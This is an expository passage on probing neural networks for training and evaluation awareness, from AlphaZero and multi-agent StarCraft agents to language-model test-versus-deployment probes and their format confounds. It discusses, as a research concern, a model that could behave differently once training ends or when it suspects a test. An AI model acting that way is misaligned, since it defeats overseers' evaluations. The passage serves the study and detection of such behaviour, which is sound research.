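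A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not recover this label from these activations with this much data. A broad search with many kinds of probe would support a stronger conclusion, but it could still test only for properties that somebody had thought of. Belinkov counts this among the method's basic limits and adds that researchers tend to choose properties they already consider relevant to the task.

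This limit matters most for training awareness. None of the 209 concepts in the AlphaZero study concerns training, so the probes did not test for it. If a network did encode something about its own updates, the encoding might not match any label people would think of, such as "this is a training game".

### Probing for whether a game is a training game

To probe for anything, researchers need examples in which the label varies. Let $T$ be 1 if a game will go into the training data and 0 if it won't, as in an exhibition match. Let $X$ be everything the network receives as input and $Z$ its activations. The *mutual information* $I(X;T)$ measures how much $X$ reveals about $T$, and it is zero if the inputs have the same distribution in both kinds of game. With fixed weights, the network computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, so $Z$ can't reveal more about $T$ than $X$ does:

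$$I(Z;T) \le I(X;T) = 0$$

McGrath and colleagues discuss the data processing inequality as a puzzle for probing in general, since it means that a network never adds information about anything. The network can only make information easier to extract. For example, an encrypted picture contains the same information as the original, but nobody can see what it shows.

Applied to $T$, the inequality implies that no probe of any kind, on any layer, could do better than always guessing the more common kind of game. This conclusion follows from how the network works rather than from an experiment, and it is far stronger than any that a failed probe could support.

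A probe can test whether a network encodes the difference between training games and matches only if researchers record both with the same weights. If they recorded training games with early versions of the network and matches with the final one, a probe could tell the games apart by the effects of the different weights, even if no version encoded the difference.

The deduction also does not rule out a representation that never varies. A network that always represented itself as being in training would satisfy $I(Z;T) = 0$, and a probe for $T$ would find nothing. But the network's outputs, like its activations, depend only on $X$, so it could not favour one kind of move during training and another afterwards. It therefore could not wait for training to end before pursuing its own aims.

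AlphaZero doesn't quite meet the condition, because its training games contain deliberate randomness. For the first 30 plies (moves by one side), it picks moves at random, in proportion to how often its search has visited them. It also adds noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero always plays the most visited move in evaluation games.

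Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 per cent of early moves in training games are odd, compared with 0.1 per cent in matches. The input contains the last eight positions and so reveals the last seven moves. The chance that at least one of them is odd is

$$1 - 0.98^7 \approx 13\% \quad\text{in training,}\qquad 1 - 0.999^7 \approx 0.7\% \quad\text{in a match.}$$

If half the games are training games, a probe that labelled a game "training" whenever it detected an odd move would be right about 56 per cent of all games, and about 95 per cent of the games it labelled "training".

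So a probe could decode $T$, but that wouldn't show that AlphaZero has a concept of training. The network would have encoded that a player had just made an odd move, which is useful in any game because it may call for an unusual reply. This too is reasoning about the set-up, and the percentages are invented.

The label would be even easier to decode in a newer system. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts roughly half its training games after a short random opening and the rest from interesting positions in its archive. A few moves into a game, the position alone would often be enough to distinguish it from an ordinary match.

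A successful probe for $T$ on AlphaZero can only be detecting clues in the position and the recent moves. If we added odd moves to the matches as a control, until both kinds of game had the same inputs, the probe would have to fall to chance, by the data processing inequality.

It would be more interesting if the network represented unrelated clues in the same way. AlphaZero never resigns in a fifth of its training games, so if matches end by resignation, a hopeless position still in play is another clue that the game is a training game. Researchers could train a probe on games that differ only in odd moves, then test it on hopeless positions without any. If the probe still classified these as training games, the network's representation would link two clues that have little in common on the board. The link could be that both suggest a training game, or that both suggest a badly played one.

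### Inputs, incentives and memory

One can argue without probing that agents like AlphaZero lacked training awareness, because they received no input about their training, got no reward for representing it, and kept no memory from one game to the next. All three claims are roughly right for AlphaZero, but they don't hold for every game agent.

Some agents have been given information about their training as input. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) trained small teams in StarCraft, with one agent controlling each soldier. The agents learned from stored episodes, but their teammates were also learning, so old episodes showed outdated teammate behaviour. The researchers therefore added two numbers to each agent's input: the number of training rounds completed when the episode was recorded, and the exploration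 rate at that time, which is the probability that an agent ignores its policy and acts at random. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 episodes, so it is a good marker of how far training had progressed.

These two numbers greatly improved the performance of agents without memory. The agents' value estimates for a single opening situation came to depend on the exploration rate in the input, and were higher at the low rates typical of late training. In this case, training did reward agents for using information about training.

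To explain why agents with a hidden state gained less from the extra numbers, Foerster and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the exploration rate from the hidden state halfway through an episode. The probe worked reasonably well even for agents that had never received the rate as an input, and better for those that had. An agent whose teammates wander aimlessly has good evidence that the episode comes from early in training.

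At least one study has successfully probed game agents for a fact about their training. The result fits the inequality, because the inputs here differ between stages of training. It also shows that an agent can pick up such a fact without memory across episodes, since half an episode was enough. Foerster and colleagues don't compare their probe with one on an untrained recurrent network, which might also retain traces of random movement.

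Decoding the exploration rate from an agent's hidden state is still far from evidence of training awareness. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents represented their own weights as something that would change. The agents needed to predict how well their team would fight, and the exploration rate is a good guide to that. Researchers could test what the hidden state encodes by placing a fully trained agent with teammates that act at random, in a battle that will never enter the training data. If the probe then gave a high exploration rate, it would be detecting how randomly the teammates were behaving.

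The claim about incentives needs a smaller qualification for AlphaZero. Its input includes a count of the moves so far, and its training games include random move choices only in the first 30 plies. An advantage at ply 10 is slightly less safe than an equal advantage at ply 31, because a random move could still throw it away. The network could therefore learn to be a little more cautious early in the game. It would then have learned an effect of the training procedure the same way it learns that opposite-coloured bishop endings are often drawn, without representing that there is a training procedure.

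It is much harder to see what incentive a game-playing agent would have to represent the updates themselves, because they come after a game and can't affect its result. The same is true of any agent whose reward depends only on the current episode.

An agent that remembered earlier episodes could notice that it now acts differently in the same situation. AlphaZero's network can't make that comparison. Some maze agents carry their hidden state from one attempt to the next, so the argument from lack of memory fails for them, though they would still need an incentive to track changes in their own behaviour. Training could still write a fact into the weights of an agent without memory, so the argument also depends on incentives.

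Probes provide only supporting evidence here. Every position in the AlphaZero probing study came from a human game, so $T$ never varied. The Atari results of Anand and colleagues give some support to the point about incentives, because they suggest that training can remove information the outputs don't need. But Belinkov gives examples of properties that persist without being useful, so training doesn't always remove them.

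The argument is strong for AlphaZero because its inputs are narrow and its training targets are simple. It gets weaker as agents receive richer inputs, and is weakest for language models.

### Language models and the test-or-deployment probe

A language model's input can contain almost anything, including a statement that the model is taking a test. Researchers can therefore look for what they call *evaluation awareness* by collecting prompts from tests and from ordinary use, and training probes to tell the two apart. An early example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions in the activations.

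Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, in which the model was talking either to "a real user" or to "an AI evaluator". The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt gave a direction that separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. A random direction did not separate them this well. In the Olmo models, where they could examine several stages of training, the separation was present before the models were trained as assistants. Training on ordinary text therefore seems to be enough to produce it, but AlphaZero was not trained on text.

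At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers showed such signs. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made these signs more common. That shows an effect on behaviour, but since the direction came from sentences about evaluators, the push may simply have made the model more likely to mention evaluation.

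The more serious confound is the format of the prompts. Benchmark questions look different from what people type into a chatbot, and comparing against a random direction does not control for this difference. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) had another model rewrite real users' prompts as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. She tested two probes on the activations of a Llama model: a standard one trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and one trained on both formats for both labels. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

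| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' prompts, rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned what a benchmark looks like. Devbunova concludes that the second probe had learned the underlying concept, but it may simply have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset and one model wrote all the rewritten questions. Her further results also suggest this, since both probes classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

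Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's dataset to test whether open models can say if a prompt comes from a test. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models reached an AUC of 0.714. With format controlled, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to chance. Probes on the activations stayed above 0.98 even after rewrites that pushed the models' own answers below chance. Steering the activations also changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not. Something in these networks separates the prompts and affects the models' behaviour, though a rewrite may leave other traces of where a prompt came from.

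Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect tests rather than training. Developers usually don't update a model's weights while testing it, and much of the material they train it on looks like a test. To probe for training awareness, researchers could give a model the same maths problem twice, once with a sentence saying that its answer will be used to update its weights and once with a sentence saying that nobody will keep the answer. A probe would easily separate the two prompts because they contain different sentences. Researchers would learn more by testing whether the same probe also responded to prompts that hinted at an update in completely different words, and whether editing the activations along the probe's direction changed how the model answered.
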